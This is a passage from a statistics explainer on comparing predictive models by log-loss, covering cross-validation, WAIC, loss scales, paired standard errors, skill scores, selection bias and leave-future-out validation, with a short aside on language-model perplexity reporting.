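| 5-fold | 5 | 1.4493 | +0.0059 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 1.4460 | +0.0026 |
| Leave-one-out | 20, or 1 with PSIS | 1.4446 | +0.0013 |
| WAIC | 1 | 1.4445 | +0.0011 |

These biases are very small compared with the noise. Across repeated samples of 20 observations, the in-sample loss has a standard deviation of about 0.15, more than 25 times the largest bias in the table. Every estimator in the table has noise of at least that order, and the estimate from the test set of four has far more. Much of this noise cancels when two models are scored on the same observations, so comparisons need their own standard errors.

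### Effective number of parameters

The total leave-one-out loss minus the total in-sample predictive loss estimates n times the optimism. The loo package reports this difference as *p_loo*, the effective number of parameters. The sum of the WAIC variances estimates the same quantity. In the election example, *p_loo* is 2.9 for a model with three parameters.

In a well-behaved model, the effective number of parameters, *p_loo*, is smaller than both n and the actual number of parameters. A larger value suggests that the model is wrong. In the normal example with true variance 4 and assumed variance 1, *p_loo* is about four, although the model has only one parameter.

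When k̂ exceeds 0.7, comparing *p_loo* with the actual number of parameters helps to explain why. If *p_loo* is far below that number, the model is probably misspecified, for example because its error distribution has tails that are too light. If *p_loo* is only somewhat below it, and the model has more than about one parameter for every five observations, the model may be very flexible. That can happen even when the model is true, in which case the analyst can keep the model but needs a better computation.

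Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the estimated effects in the eight schools data by factors from 0.1 to 4 while keeping the standard errors fixed. WAIC, PSIS and exact leave-one-out largely agreed up to a factor of about 1.5. Beyond that, the schools differed so much that each school's result was almost the only information about its own effect, and WAIC and PSIS became poor approximations of exact leave-one-out.

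WAIC and leave-one-out disagree partly because they estimate different losses. WAIC uses each school's own result, so it estimates the loss on a repeat of the experiment in the same school. Leave-one-out estimates the loss on a school whose result was not used in the fit. As the schools' effects become more spread out, WAIC's effective number of parameters tends towards half the number of schools, while the leave-one-out loss grows without limit. The difference between the leave-one-out loss and the in-sample loss can then exceed the number of parameters.

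Vehtari and colleagues also simulated data like these, with 100 training sets at each of 30 levels of spread, and scored the estimates against fresh data. As the effects became widely spread, the errors of the approximations kept growing, while the error of exact leave-one-out stayed bounded. At moderate spreads, the approximations were more accurate than exact leave-one-out because their bias towards the in-sample loss made them less variable. PSIS had the best balance among the approximations.

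## Putting losses from samples of different size on one scale

The election model's leave-one-out loss was 43.8 nats in total over 15 elections, while the normal model's was a mean of 1.4446 nats per observation. Dividing 43.8 by 15 gives 2.92 nats per election, which is on the same scale as 1.4446. The two losses still do not show which model is better, because the election model predicts vote shares and the normal model predicts invented measurements.

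### Mean, total and deviance

Published log-losses come on three scales. Machine-learning papers and software such as scikit-learn mostly give the mean per observation. The loo package gives the total over all observations, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. AIC and DIC use the deviance, which is twice the total loss. The table gives the result for the wells model (3,020 people) on all three scales.

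| Scale | Where it appears | Wells model | Correction per parameter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | scikit-learn, Watanabe's WAIC | 0.652 | 1/n | s/√n |
| Total loss | loo, as elpd with a minus sign | 1,968.5 | 1 | s√n |
| Deviance | AIC, DIC | 3,937.0 | 2 | 2s√n |

In the last column, s is the standard deviation of the individual losses. The formula for the total comes from Stan's glossary for the loo package, and the other two follow by dividing it by n or multiplying it by 2.

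*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* attributes the use of the deviance to history. The deviance's factor of two is somewhat convenient. If the errors are normal with variance 1, the deviance is the sum of squared errors plus a constant. Also, adding a useless parameter to a correct model lowers the in-sample deviance by 1 on average.

The same name can stand for numbers on different scales. Watanabe's WAIC is a mean loss, so it would be about 0.652 for the wells model. Gelman and his co-authors multiply it by 2n to put it on AIC's scale, which gives about 3,937. They also use "elpd" for the expected score on one new observation, but the loo package uses it for the sum over a whole data set.

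For yes/no outcomes, a reader can find out which scale an unlabelled figure is on by comparing it with the loss from forecasting 50% every time. On the wells data, that forecast has a mean loss of 0.693, a total loss of 2,093 and a deviance of 4,187, and a useful model should come in below the matching figure. A reader who mistook a deviance of 3,937 for a total loss would get 1.30 nats per person, almost twice the mean loss of the 50% forecast, and would know that something was wrong.

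Differences between models convert in the same way, and they can look small on one scale and large on another. An advantage of 0.01 nats per observation is 8 nats over 800 observations, or 16 on the deviance scale. The product of the better model's 800 probabilities is then about 3,000 times as large as the other model's. An AIC difference of 10 on the wells data is 5 nats in total and 0.0017 nats per person.

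### An example with 800 fitted and 200 held-out observations

A model has a total loss of 480 nats on the 800 observations used to fit it and 130 nats on 200 held-out ones. The mean losses per observation are 0.60 and 0.65 nats, so the model does slightly worse on the held-out data. The held-out total is smaller only because it has a quarter as many terms.

To compare totals instead, an analyst might multiply the held-out loss of 130 nats by 4, which gives 520 nats per 800 observations. This is 40 nats worse than 480. The calculation is correct, but the result is easy to misread.

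Suppose the individual losses are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 520 is a total over 200 observations multiplied by 4. The original total has a standard error of 0.5 × √200, or 7 nats, and multiplying by 4 raises that to 28, so the deficit of 40 nats is only 1.4 standard errors. Treating the 520 as a total over 800 observations would give a standard error of 0.5 × √800, or 14 nats, and make the deficit look like almost three standard errors.

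If the model has 20 parameters, we should also expect about half of the gap, because the k/n rule from the previous section gives an optimism of 20/800, or 0.025 nats per observation. The fitted sample adds noise too, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.5²/200 + 0.5²/800), or 0.040.

| | Per observation | Scaled to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss minus in-sample loss | 0.050 | 40 |
| Expected optimism | 0.025 | 20 |
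| Remainder | 0.025 | 20 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.040 | 32 |

The remainder is about 0.6 standard errors, so these data give no reason to think that the model is failing on new cases.

Even with a million held-out observations, the 800 fitted ones would leave a standard error of 0.018, so a remainder of 0.025 would be 1.4 standard errors. These standard errors may also be too small. Stan's glossary warns that when there are few observations, or when the model is badly wrong, the true standard error can be twice the computed one. The formula also ignores skewness, and log-losses usually have a long tail on the high side.

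### What dividing by n leaves in

Dividing the total log-loss by the number of cases removes neither optimism nor the effect of training set size. Estimating k parameters from n observations adds about k/(2n) to the held-out loss per case. With 20 parameters, this is 0.050 after fitting to 200 observations and 0.0125 after fitting to 800. Two teams that fit the same model to data sets of these sizes and test it on the same cases could therefore report losses that differ by about 0.0375.

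The ranking of two models can also change with the size of the training set. Suppose a model with 5 parameters would have a loss of 0.640 if its parameters were known exactly, and a model with 20 parameters would have a loss of 0.620. Adding k/(2n) to each gives their expected held-out losses.

| Fitted observations | 5 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6525 | 0.6700 |
| 375 | 0.6467 | 0.6467 |
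| 800 | 0.6431 | 0.6325 |

A test after fitting to 200 cases favours the small model, and it would be the wrong choice for someone about to fit 800.

Many regression programs silently drop every row that lacks a value for one of the predictors, so models with different predictors may be scored on different numbers of rows. Suppose 40 of 800 patients never had a certain blood test. A model without the test uses 800 rows, and a model with it uses 760. With both models averaging 0.60 nats per row, the second model's total loss is 24 nats lower even if the test is worthless. This lowers its AIC by 48, before the penalty for the extra parameter. Comparing mean losses removes this error, but the 40 patients without a test may be unusually easy or hard to predict, which would still bias the comparison. Scoring both models on the 760 rows they share avoids both problems.

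Dependence between observations is harder to see, because the mean loss often still looks normal. Suppose the 800 rows are 20 visits by each of 40 patients, and the losses on any two visits by the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if the rows were independent. The standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.039, the same as for about 167 independent observations.

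Dependence can bias the held-out loss too. If the analyst sets aside 200 visits at random, nearly every held-out visit belongs to a patient whose other visits were used to fit the model. If the model has an effect for each patient, those effects were estimated partly from these patients' other visits, so the held-out loss will underestimate the loss on new patients. To estimate the loss on new patients, the analyst has to set aside all the visits of some patients.

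Time series have the same problem with neighbouring dates. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* mentions h-block cross-validation, which removes the observation to be predicted and the h observations on either side, for series whose dependence reaches back only a limited distance. The paper noted in 2013 that nobody had proposed a similar variation of the information criteria.

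### Samples that are easier or harder to predict

Some samples are harder to predict than others. A forecaster who knows only an event's base rate (the share of cases in which it happens) gives every case the same probability. Her log-loss is the event's entropy, which depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Log-loss of the base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
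| 20% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

A log-loss of 0.30 is poor for an event that happens 5% of the time, slightly better than always predicting the base rate at 10%, and very good at 50%.

A difference in how often the event occurs can account for part of a gap between fitted and held-out loss. Suppose the event happened in 296 of the 800 fitted cases in the example (37%) and in 80 of the 200 held-out ones (40%). A forecaster who predicts 37% for every case has a loss of 0.659 on the fitted cases and 0.675 on the held-out ones, so the held-out sample is harder by 0.016 for a forecast that doesn't use the model. With 200 held-out cases, chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points, and that difference contributes some of the noise in the gap of 0.05.

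Samples with the same base rate can differ in how predictable their outcomes are. Suppose half the patients in each of two hospitals have a complication. In the first, every patient has a true risk of either 10% or 90%, and in the second the risks are 40% or 60%. A perfect model, which knows each patient's risk, has a loss of 0.325 in the first hospital and 0.673 in the second, while the base-rate forecaster has a loss of 0.693 in both. A mediocre model in the first hospital can therefore have a lower loss than a perfect one in the second.

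Gneiting and Raftery state that scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. When the sets differ, they call for considerable care in separating how predictable the events were from how good the forecasts were. Their example is the weather, which is much easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a score excellent for one location might be poor for another.

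Comparing two models on the same cases is easy when the analyst has both models, since each can produce probabilities for those cases. It is harder with published figures, where one paper may report a loss of 0.45 in its own patients and another a loss of 0.52 in different ones. Without the individual predictions or the models, the reader can't tell whether the second model is worse or its patients' outcomes were harder to predict.

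### Skill scores

Atmospheric scientists deal with different levels of predictability by comparing each forecast with a simple reference forecast for the same cases. In terms of losses, the skill score is

skill = (reference loss − model loss) / (reference loss − ideal loss)

A perfect forecast scores 1, the reference scores 0, and any forecast worse than the reference has a negative score. For yes/no events the ideal log-loss is 0, so the score is 1 − model loss / reference loss. When the reference is a model with only an intercept and both losses are in-sample, this score is McFadden's pseudo-R², which many regression programs print.

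Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 on data with a base rate of 10%, and another has a loss of 0.60 on data with a base rate of 50%. Their skill scores are 0.08 and 0.13, so the second model improves more on its reference even though its loss is twice as high.

A skill score depends heavily on the choice of reference. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual reference as a climatological forecast, such as a smoothed version of Seattle's past temperatures on July 4. The invented week of rain forecasts has a log-loss of 0.392, which gives a skill of 0.43 against a forecaster who always says 50%. If it had rained on 20% of such days in the past, the skill against that record would be 0.63. Against the 60% of days on which it rained that week, the skill would be 0.42, but nobody could have known the 60% rate in advance.

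Skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The denominator depends on the outcome, so a forecaster can improve her expected skill score by shifting her forecasts away from her beliefs and towards outcomes for which the denominator is small.

The effect is very large for a single forecast. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and the forecaster also believes the probability is 10%. The reference loss is 2.303 if the event happens and 0.105 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes a nat of loss count about 22 times as much when the event doesn't happen. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected skill of zero, since it equals the reference, while a forecast of 0.5% has an expected skill of 0.73.

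The incentive shrinks when the analyst adds up the losses over many forecasts before dividing, because the denominator then hardly depends on any one outcome. With 100 independent forecasts of this kind, the best forecast to announce is about 9.4% instead of 10%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier skill score the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery think similar arguments may apply to other scores. They also reject a claim from 2004 that the Brier skill score is, strictly speaking, proper.

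The impropriety matters most for small samples and for averages of skill scores from many small groups. Analysts can avoid it by subtracting the reference loss instead of dividing by it. The forecaster has no influence on the reference loss, so the difference is still strictly proper. The two models above improve on their base rates by 0.025 and 0.093 nats per case. These differences aren't on a fully common scale, because the largest possible improvement is 0.325 nats on the first data set and 0.693 nats on the second.

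### Why a smaller gap does not make a better model

People often judge a model by how close its held-out loss is to its in-sample loss, measured as a difference or a ratio. Here are two models, each fitted to the same 800 observations and tested on the same 200.

| Model | In-sample loss | Held-out loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 1.28 |

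B has a much larger gap than A and overfits more, but it also has the lower held-out loss. Its held-out loss of 0.64 already includes any harm from overfitting, so penalizing B for the gap as well would count that harm twice. A forecaster who always predicts 50% has a gap of zero and a ratio of 1, but does worse than both models.

With only 200 test cases, the advantage of 0.01 may be noise. If so, the two models are tied, and the gap still gives no reason to prefer A. The next section covers the standard error of such paired differences.

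The gap can help diagnose how much a model would gain from better parameter estimates. If the k/n rule holds, a model's loss with perfectly estimated parameters is about midway between its fitted and held-out losses, or about 0.57 for B and 0.625 for A. So B probably has more to gain from further data or a stronger prior. This is only a rough guide, because a gap of 0.14 on 800 observations corresponds to more than 100 parameters, where the rule begins to fail.

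Ratios have another problem when outcomes are continuous, because the losses can be negative. A model with an in-sample loss of −0.05 and a held-out loss of 0.05 has a ratio of −1, which has no useful interpretation.

### What counts as one observation

A mean per observation depends on what the analyst counts as an observation. The definition of predictive accuracy in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* requires an agreed division of the data into individual points. Many data sets can reasonably be divided in several ways.

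Suppose a model gives each of 10 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and 3 of them have one. The total loss is 6.109 if the data are scored as ten yes/no outcomes and 1.321 if they are scored as a single count, 3 out of 10. The difference is ln 120, or 4.787, because there are 120 ways to choose which three patients had the complication. This constant is the same for every model, so it cancels when both models are scored on data in the same format, but not when an analyst computes one model's AIC from patient-level data and the other's from hospital counts.

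Dividing the total loss by the number of visits gives every visit equal weight, while averaging within each patient first gives every patient equal weight. Suppose one patient at a clinic made 31 visits and nine patients made one visit each. Model 1 has a loss of 0.3 on each of the frequent visitor's visits and 0.7 on each of the others, while Model 2 has a loss of 0.5 on every visit. Model 1 has the lower mean loss per visit (0.39 against 0.5), but Model 2 has the lower mean loss per patient (0.5 against 0.66).

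| | Mean per visit | Mean per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model 1 is better for a clinic that wants to plan its daily workload, and Model 2 is better for one that wants to serve a typical patient.

The same question arises for language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its loss on the last depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token. A mean loss of 0.693 gives a perplexity of 2, the same as guessing between two equally likely tokens every time.

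Losses per token are hard to compare across families of models because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 nats on the same document, which one tokenizer splits into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,100. The mean losses are 0.769 and 0.909 and the perplexities 2.16 and 2.48, although both models gave the document the same probability. Dividing both totals by the number of characters gives equal means. The mixture of texts also affects the mean loss. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, observe that evaluations commonly report perplexity on one held-out pool, even though the pool contains many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures fit separately for 546 domains of English and code.

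In November 2026, OpenAI published its perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models, all scored on one fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own code. The mean loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so the annual fall in perplexity went from 2% to 14%. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). Keeping the text fixed makes the series far more comparable, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026),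 raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. In December, Anthropic replied with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. It doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and he argues that it is easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

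### Units of a continuous outcome

A probability density is a probability per unit of measurement, so changing the unit of a continuous outcome changes the loss. Suppose a model predicts a person's height with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and the person's height equals the mean. The density is 1.995 per metre, so the loss is −0.690 nats. In centimetres the density is 0.01995 and the loss is 3.915 nats, which is higher by ln 100, or 4.605. Over 800 people the totals would differ by 3,684 nats.

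Similarly, log-loss is 0.588 higher for temperatures in Fahrenheit than for the same temperatures in Celsius, because a degree Celsius is 1.8 times as large as a degree Fahrenheit. This constant cancels when we compare two models that use the same unit.

Standardising the outcome, which many analysts do before fitting, also changes its unit, because it divides the outcome by its standard deviation. Standardising two samples separately therefore gives each its own unit. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the offset between the two losses is ln 2, or 0.693. Using the standard deviation of the fitted data for both samples avoids this.

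A logarithmic transformation changes the loss by a different amount for each observation. The density of y equals the density of ln y divided by y, so

loss for y = loss for ln y + ln y

In the earlier Stata example, the model of the logarithm of blood pressure had a mean loss of −0.518. Comparing it with a model of blood pressure itself requires adding the mean of ln y over the same people. If everyone's pressure were 120, that mean would be 4.787 and the loss would become 4.269. Without this step, the comparison would favor the model of the logarithm by almost 5 nats per person, whichever model was better.

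The skill score formula also fails for continuous outcomes. A forecast that puts all its probability on the exact value that occurs has an infinite density and a loss of minus infinity. This makes the formula's denominator infinite, so every model with a finite loss has a skill of zero. Subtracting the reference loss still works, and it also cancels the effect of the outcome's unit of measurement.

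Models can treat counts as discrete or continuous, which puts their log-losses on different scales. A Poisson model gives a probability to exactly 7 hospital admissions, while a normal model gives a density at 7. To make the losses comparable, the analyst can score the normal model on the probability it gives to the interval from 6.5 to 7.5.

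## Deciding whether one model predicts better

Two models almost never have exactly the same held-out loss, and the one with the lower loss may simply have been lucky in the cases it faced. The analyst can judge this by comparing the models one case at a time:

1. score both models on the same held-out observations;
2. subtract one model's loss from the other's for each observation;
3. add up the differences, or average them; and
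4. compute a standard error from how much the differences vary.

If dᵢ is the difference for observation i and d̄ is the mean difference, the standard error of the total is

√[ n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

The held-out losses can come from a test set or from leave-one-out cross-validation. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' losses on n held-out observations. The standard error of the summed difference is s√n, and the standard error of the mean difference is s/√n.

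### Why pairing matters

Suppose a rival to the rain model gave the outcomes of the same five days probabilities of 0.75, 0.65, 0.37, 0.87 and 0.66.

| Day | Rain model's loss | Rival's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.223 | 0.288 | 0.065 |
| Tuesday | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.074 |
| Wednesday | 0.916 | 0.994 | 0.078 |
| Thursday | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Friday | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.059 |
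| Total | 1.958 | 2.267 | 0.309 |

Both models had high losses on Wednesday and low losses on Thursday, so the losses vary far more than the differences between the models do. The rain model's mean lead is 0.062. The standard error computed from the paired differences is 0.0078, so the lead is about eight standard errors. If we treated the two columns of losses as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 0.201 and the lead would look like noise.

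The ratio is also about eight for totals, where the difference is 0.309 and its standard error is 0.039. Going from a mean to a total multiplies both numbers by n, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Dividing a total difference by the standard error of a mean makes the ratio n times too large.

In the previous section, model B had a held-out loss of 0.64 on 200 cases and model A had 0.65, which did not settle whether B was better. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The case-by-case differences then have a standard deviation of 0.22, and their mean has a standard error of 0.016. B's lead of 0.01 is about 0.6 standard errors. If the error follows a normal distribution, B has a 74% chance of being the better model, which is weak evidence. A lead of this size would reach two standard errors with 2,000 cases, or with 20,000 if the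 losses were not paired by case.

### When the standard error misleads

On a separate test set of independent cases, the formula above is the usual standard error of a sum. In cross-validation, the differences are not independent, because each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula estimates the variance of a cross-validation score without bias in every case.

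Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, worked out when the usual standard error is good enough. For each setting, they simulated 2,000 data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations and measured the true difference between the fitted models on another 4,000 data sets. They found that the normal approximation fails when the models make nearly identical predictions, when outliers contradict both models, or when there are few observations.

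Suppose two models make nearly identical predictions, and the larger one has one extra coefficient whose true value is zero. Let z be the coefficient's estimate divided by its standard error. Across data sets, z varies like a standard normal variable. In a large sample, the extra coefficient lowers the total in-sample loss by z²/2, and the leave-one-out correction adds 1 nat. But on new data of the same size, the coefficient raises the total loss by z²/2.

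| z | Larger model's lead in cross-validation | Larger model's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −4.5 |

The larger model's estimated advantage tends to rise as its true advantage falls. A chance pattern that runs through the whole sample makes the larger model look good on every left-out observation, and the same pattern does the most harm to its predictions on new data.

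The larger model looks better than it is by z² − 1. This error is strongly skewed, and more data does not reduce the skew, because z has the same distribution at any sample size. For a comparison of this kind, Sivula and colleagues prove that the skewness approaches 2.83 in absolute value as the sample grows. The computed standard error is also usually too small. In this example, the standard error is about |z| and the error's standard deviation is 1.41, so the standard error is too small in 84% of data sets.

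This failure usually does little harm, since two models with nearly identical predictions are about equally useful. In a simple model, the analyst can learn more from the posterior of the extra coefficient. If the coefficient's true value is not zero, the difference grows with the sample size and the skewness fades.

In some of the simulations, one observation was 20 standard deviations from both models' predictions. This biased the cross-validated difference between the models. Depending on the setting, the bias exaggerated the better model's advantage, understated it, or made the worse model look better. A more accurate standard error would not help, because the interval would still be centered on a biased estimate. The remedy is to check each model against the data, and improve it if necessary, before comparing them.

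With fewer than about 100 observations, the standard error tends to be too small, even if the models are sound and their predictions differ. If the models are similar or slightly wrong, the comparison needs more observations.

Sivula and colleagues then tried six variations, including a Poisson model, a hierarchical model, a spline and 10-fold cross-validation, and found much the same behaviour. With 128 observations and a moderate difference between the models, the normal approximation worked well in all six. The Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the differences random weights instead of assuming a normal distribution, had no practical advantage.

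### Milk, sleep and roaches

Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, applied these findings to three real data sets. The differences in the table are totals in nats, and the last column relies on the normal approximation being right.

| Data | Better model | Compared with | Difference | Standard error | Chance of being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate milk | Two predictors | No predictors | 4.0 | 2.4 | 95% |
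| Sleep, normal errors | Own slope per person | Common slope | 13 | 9.8 | 91% |
| Sleep, Student-t errors | Own slope per person | Common slope | 45 | 8.6 | Nearly 100% |
| Roaches | Extra zeros | No extra zeros | 23 | 6.9 | 99.95% |
| Roaches | Extra zeros, with a spline | Extra zeros | 2.4 | 3.2 | 78% |

The milk data cover 17 primate species. The models use a species' body mass and the share of its brain that is neocortex to predict how much energy its milk contains. Adding only the brain measure raises the total loss by 0.8, and adding only body mass lowers it by just 0.06. The two predictors are correlated and mask each other's effects, so the model needs both.

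A lead of 4.0 with a standard error of 2.4 gives a 95% chance that the model with both predictors is better. With 17 observations the standard error is probably too small, so Vehtari doubles it as a rough correction based on Bengio and Grandvalet's work. The lead is then 0.8 standard errors, and the chance falls to about 80%. He considers this quite good for 17 species but recommends collecting more data. The posterior gives clearer evidence, since the 95% intervals for both coefficients exclude zero.

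The model with both predictors leads the one with only body mass by 3.9, almost the same as its lead over the model with no predictors, but the standard error is 1.6 instead of 2.4. It is smaller because paired differences in log-loss vary less when the two models' predictions are more alike.

The sleep data are the reaction times of 18 people who slept three hours a night for a week. Both models give each person a separate starting level. The first also gives each person a separate rate of slowing down, while the second gives everyone the same rate. With normally distributed errors, the first model leads by 13, or 1.3 standard errors. It predicts nearly every observation better, but two outlying reaction times produce very large differences in loss and inflate the standard error. With Student-t errors, which allow for occasional extreme values, the lead grows to 45 and the standard error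 shrinks slightly, so the ratio rises to 5.2. The Student-t version of the first model also beats its normal version by 41, with a standard error of 14.

Monte Carlo error affects these numbers slightly. In another run of the same analysis, Vehtari got a lead of 12 nats instead of 13 for the normal models. A difference of 1 nat doesn't matter here but could change the outcome of a close comparison.

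The last data set contains counts of roaches caught in traps in about 260 apartments. A model that allows for extra zeros (apartments with no roaches) predicts better than one that does not, by 23, or 3.3 standard errors. There are well over 100 observations and the difference is not small, so the normal approximation should hold. A simple Poisson model predicts worse by 4,634, with a standard error of 685. That standard error is unreliable because the Poisson model fits badly, but no plausible correction could make the model competitive. Replacing a hand-picked transformation with a spline, a flexible curve, gains only 2.4, so the analyst can use either version.

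### Is a total difference under 4 small?

Vehtari's *Cross-validation FAQ* gives a rule based on these results. If the total difference is under 4 nats, it is small, and the standard error hardly matters. If it is over 4 nats, the standard error is a fairly reliable guide, provided there are more than 100 observations and neither model is badly wrong.

One reason for the threshold of 4 is that the standard error is often too small for leads below it. Another comes from model averaging, which combines the models' predictions instead of choosing between them. A common formula gives the better of two models the weight 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead. A lead of 4 gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so dropping the weaker model changes little. With a lead of 2 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the weaker model still affects the combined prediction.

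A user of the Stan forum objected, in *Relationship between elpd differences and likelihood ratios*, that the rule is much stricter than classical practice. Through overfitting, an extra parameter widens the gap between in-sample and held-out loss by about 1 nat, so it improves the estimated held-out loss only if it lowers the in-sample loss by more than 1 nat. A reduction of 1 nat corresponds to a p-value of 0.157 in a likelihood-ratio test, the standard way of comparing a model with a smaller version of itself. To improve the held-out loss by 4 nats, the parameter must lower the in-sample loss by 5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.00157.

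The arithmetic is correct and matches the example of the useless coefficient. Cross-validation gives the larger model a lead whenever z² is above 2, which happens in 15.7% of data sets, and a lead of more than 4 whenever z² is above 10, which happens in 0.157% of them. But the reply on the forum was that the two thresholds serve different purposes. A difference under 4 calls for further thought and does not mean that the extra parameter is useless. An analyst with good reasons can choose a model on a smaller difference, provided the reasons are explicit.

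*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) describes three options when two models are within 4 nats of each other. The analyst can average them, keep both, or choose the more complex one if its priors are reasonable. The paper does not propose 4 as a hard threshold.

The rule is also of little use for judging practical importance, because it applies to totals. Four nats over 17 species is 0.24 nats per species, a large improvement if it is real. Four nats over the 3,020 people in the wells survey is 0.0013 nats per person, which is negligible. Calling a difference of 3 nats "small" is therefore misleading when the data set is tiny, because the models may differ a lot even though there are too few data to confirm it.

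### Picking the best of many models

Comparing many models makes selection-induced bias more of a problem. The model with the lowest estimated loss is likely to be one whose loss was underestimated by chance, so its estimated loss is too low on average.

McLatchie and Vehtari estimate how large the effect is when no model is better than the baseline. If the K estimated leads over the baseline behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest is about

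σ × Φ⁻¹( (K − 0.5)/K )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 2 nats, the best-looking model's lead by luck alone is:

| Number of models | Expected lead of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 |

With two models the bias is negligible compared with the usual noise, but with 100 models chance would produce a lead of more than 4. In practice σ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the better half of the models, without further fits.

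For example, a trial gave mothers monthly cash grants and measured their children's brain activity a year later. McLatchie and Vehtari fitted ten models to the data, used the middle-ranked one as a baseline, and computed how far ahead of it the best of the other nine would be by luck. One model's lead was clearly above this threshold, so selecting it was safe. Another's was very close to the threshold, and they suggest averaging the two models if selection bias is a concern.

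The model with the lowest estimated loss can be a good choice even when that estimate is biased. In one simulation with 100 observations and up to 100 candidate models, the selected model's estimated loss was much too low when the true effect was weak, but it predicted hardly worse than the best model. Choosing predictors one at a time is riskier, because each step selects a new model and the biases accumulate.

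A test set that played no part in the selection gives an estimate of the winner's loss that is not biased by the selection. Nested cross-validation also avoids this bias by repeating the whole selection inside every fold, but it takes many more fits and does not improve the choice itself. When there are only a few models, Sivula and colleagues recommend comparing each with the best one, and averaging the models if the best is not clearly ahead. When there are many, they advise against choosing directly by cross-validation and recommend fitting one large model with careful priors, then looking for a smaller one that reproduces its predictions.

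### Single observations, whole groups

A comparison on held-out data shows only which model is better at the kind of prediction tested. In the sleep study, leave-one-out removes a single reaction time and keeps the same person's other nights, so the 45-nat lead is for predicting another night for one of these 18 people. Comparing the models on new people, like the new patients in the previous section, requires leaving out all of a person's data at once.

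Vehtari gives a similar example from polling. A model that explains poll results by demographics may never be used to predict results in a new American state, but leaving out one state at a time tests whether what it has learned carries over between states. He suggests that psychologists usually care more about generalising to new people than to another trial with the same person.

Leaving out groups also changes the standard error. If the analyst scores all of a group's observations jointly, each group provides one difference, and Sivula and colleagues expect the number of groups to determine how reliable the standard error is. In the earlier example of 800 visits by 40 patients, the formula should use 40 differences, one per patient, which is a small sample by the rule of thumb of 100 observations.

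### Leaving out the future

In a time series, leave-one-out only tests how well a model fills a gap between known dates, which is much easier than forecasting. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, propose predicting each observation only from the ones before it:

1. choose a minimum number of observations, such as the first 20 years;
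2. fit the model to those and predict the next observation;
3. add that observation to the fitted data and predict the one after it; and
4. continue to the end of the series and add up the losses.

Doing this directly requires refitting the model for every prediction. The paper's shortcut reuses the posterior draws from the last fit, weighting each draw by the probability it gives to the observations added since that fit. It refits the model only when k̂ for these weights exceeds 0.7.

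The paper tests this on the water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972, using a model that predicts each year partly from the four before it. After the first 20 years, 78 remained to predict. The table also includes a reconstruction of cherry blossom dates in Japan that begins in the ninth century.

| Series | One fit per prediction | Shortcut | Refits | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Huron | 93.5 | 93.6 | 3 | 88.9 |
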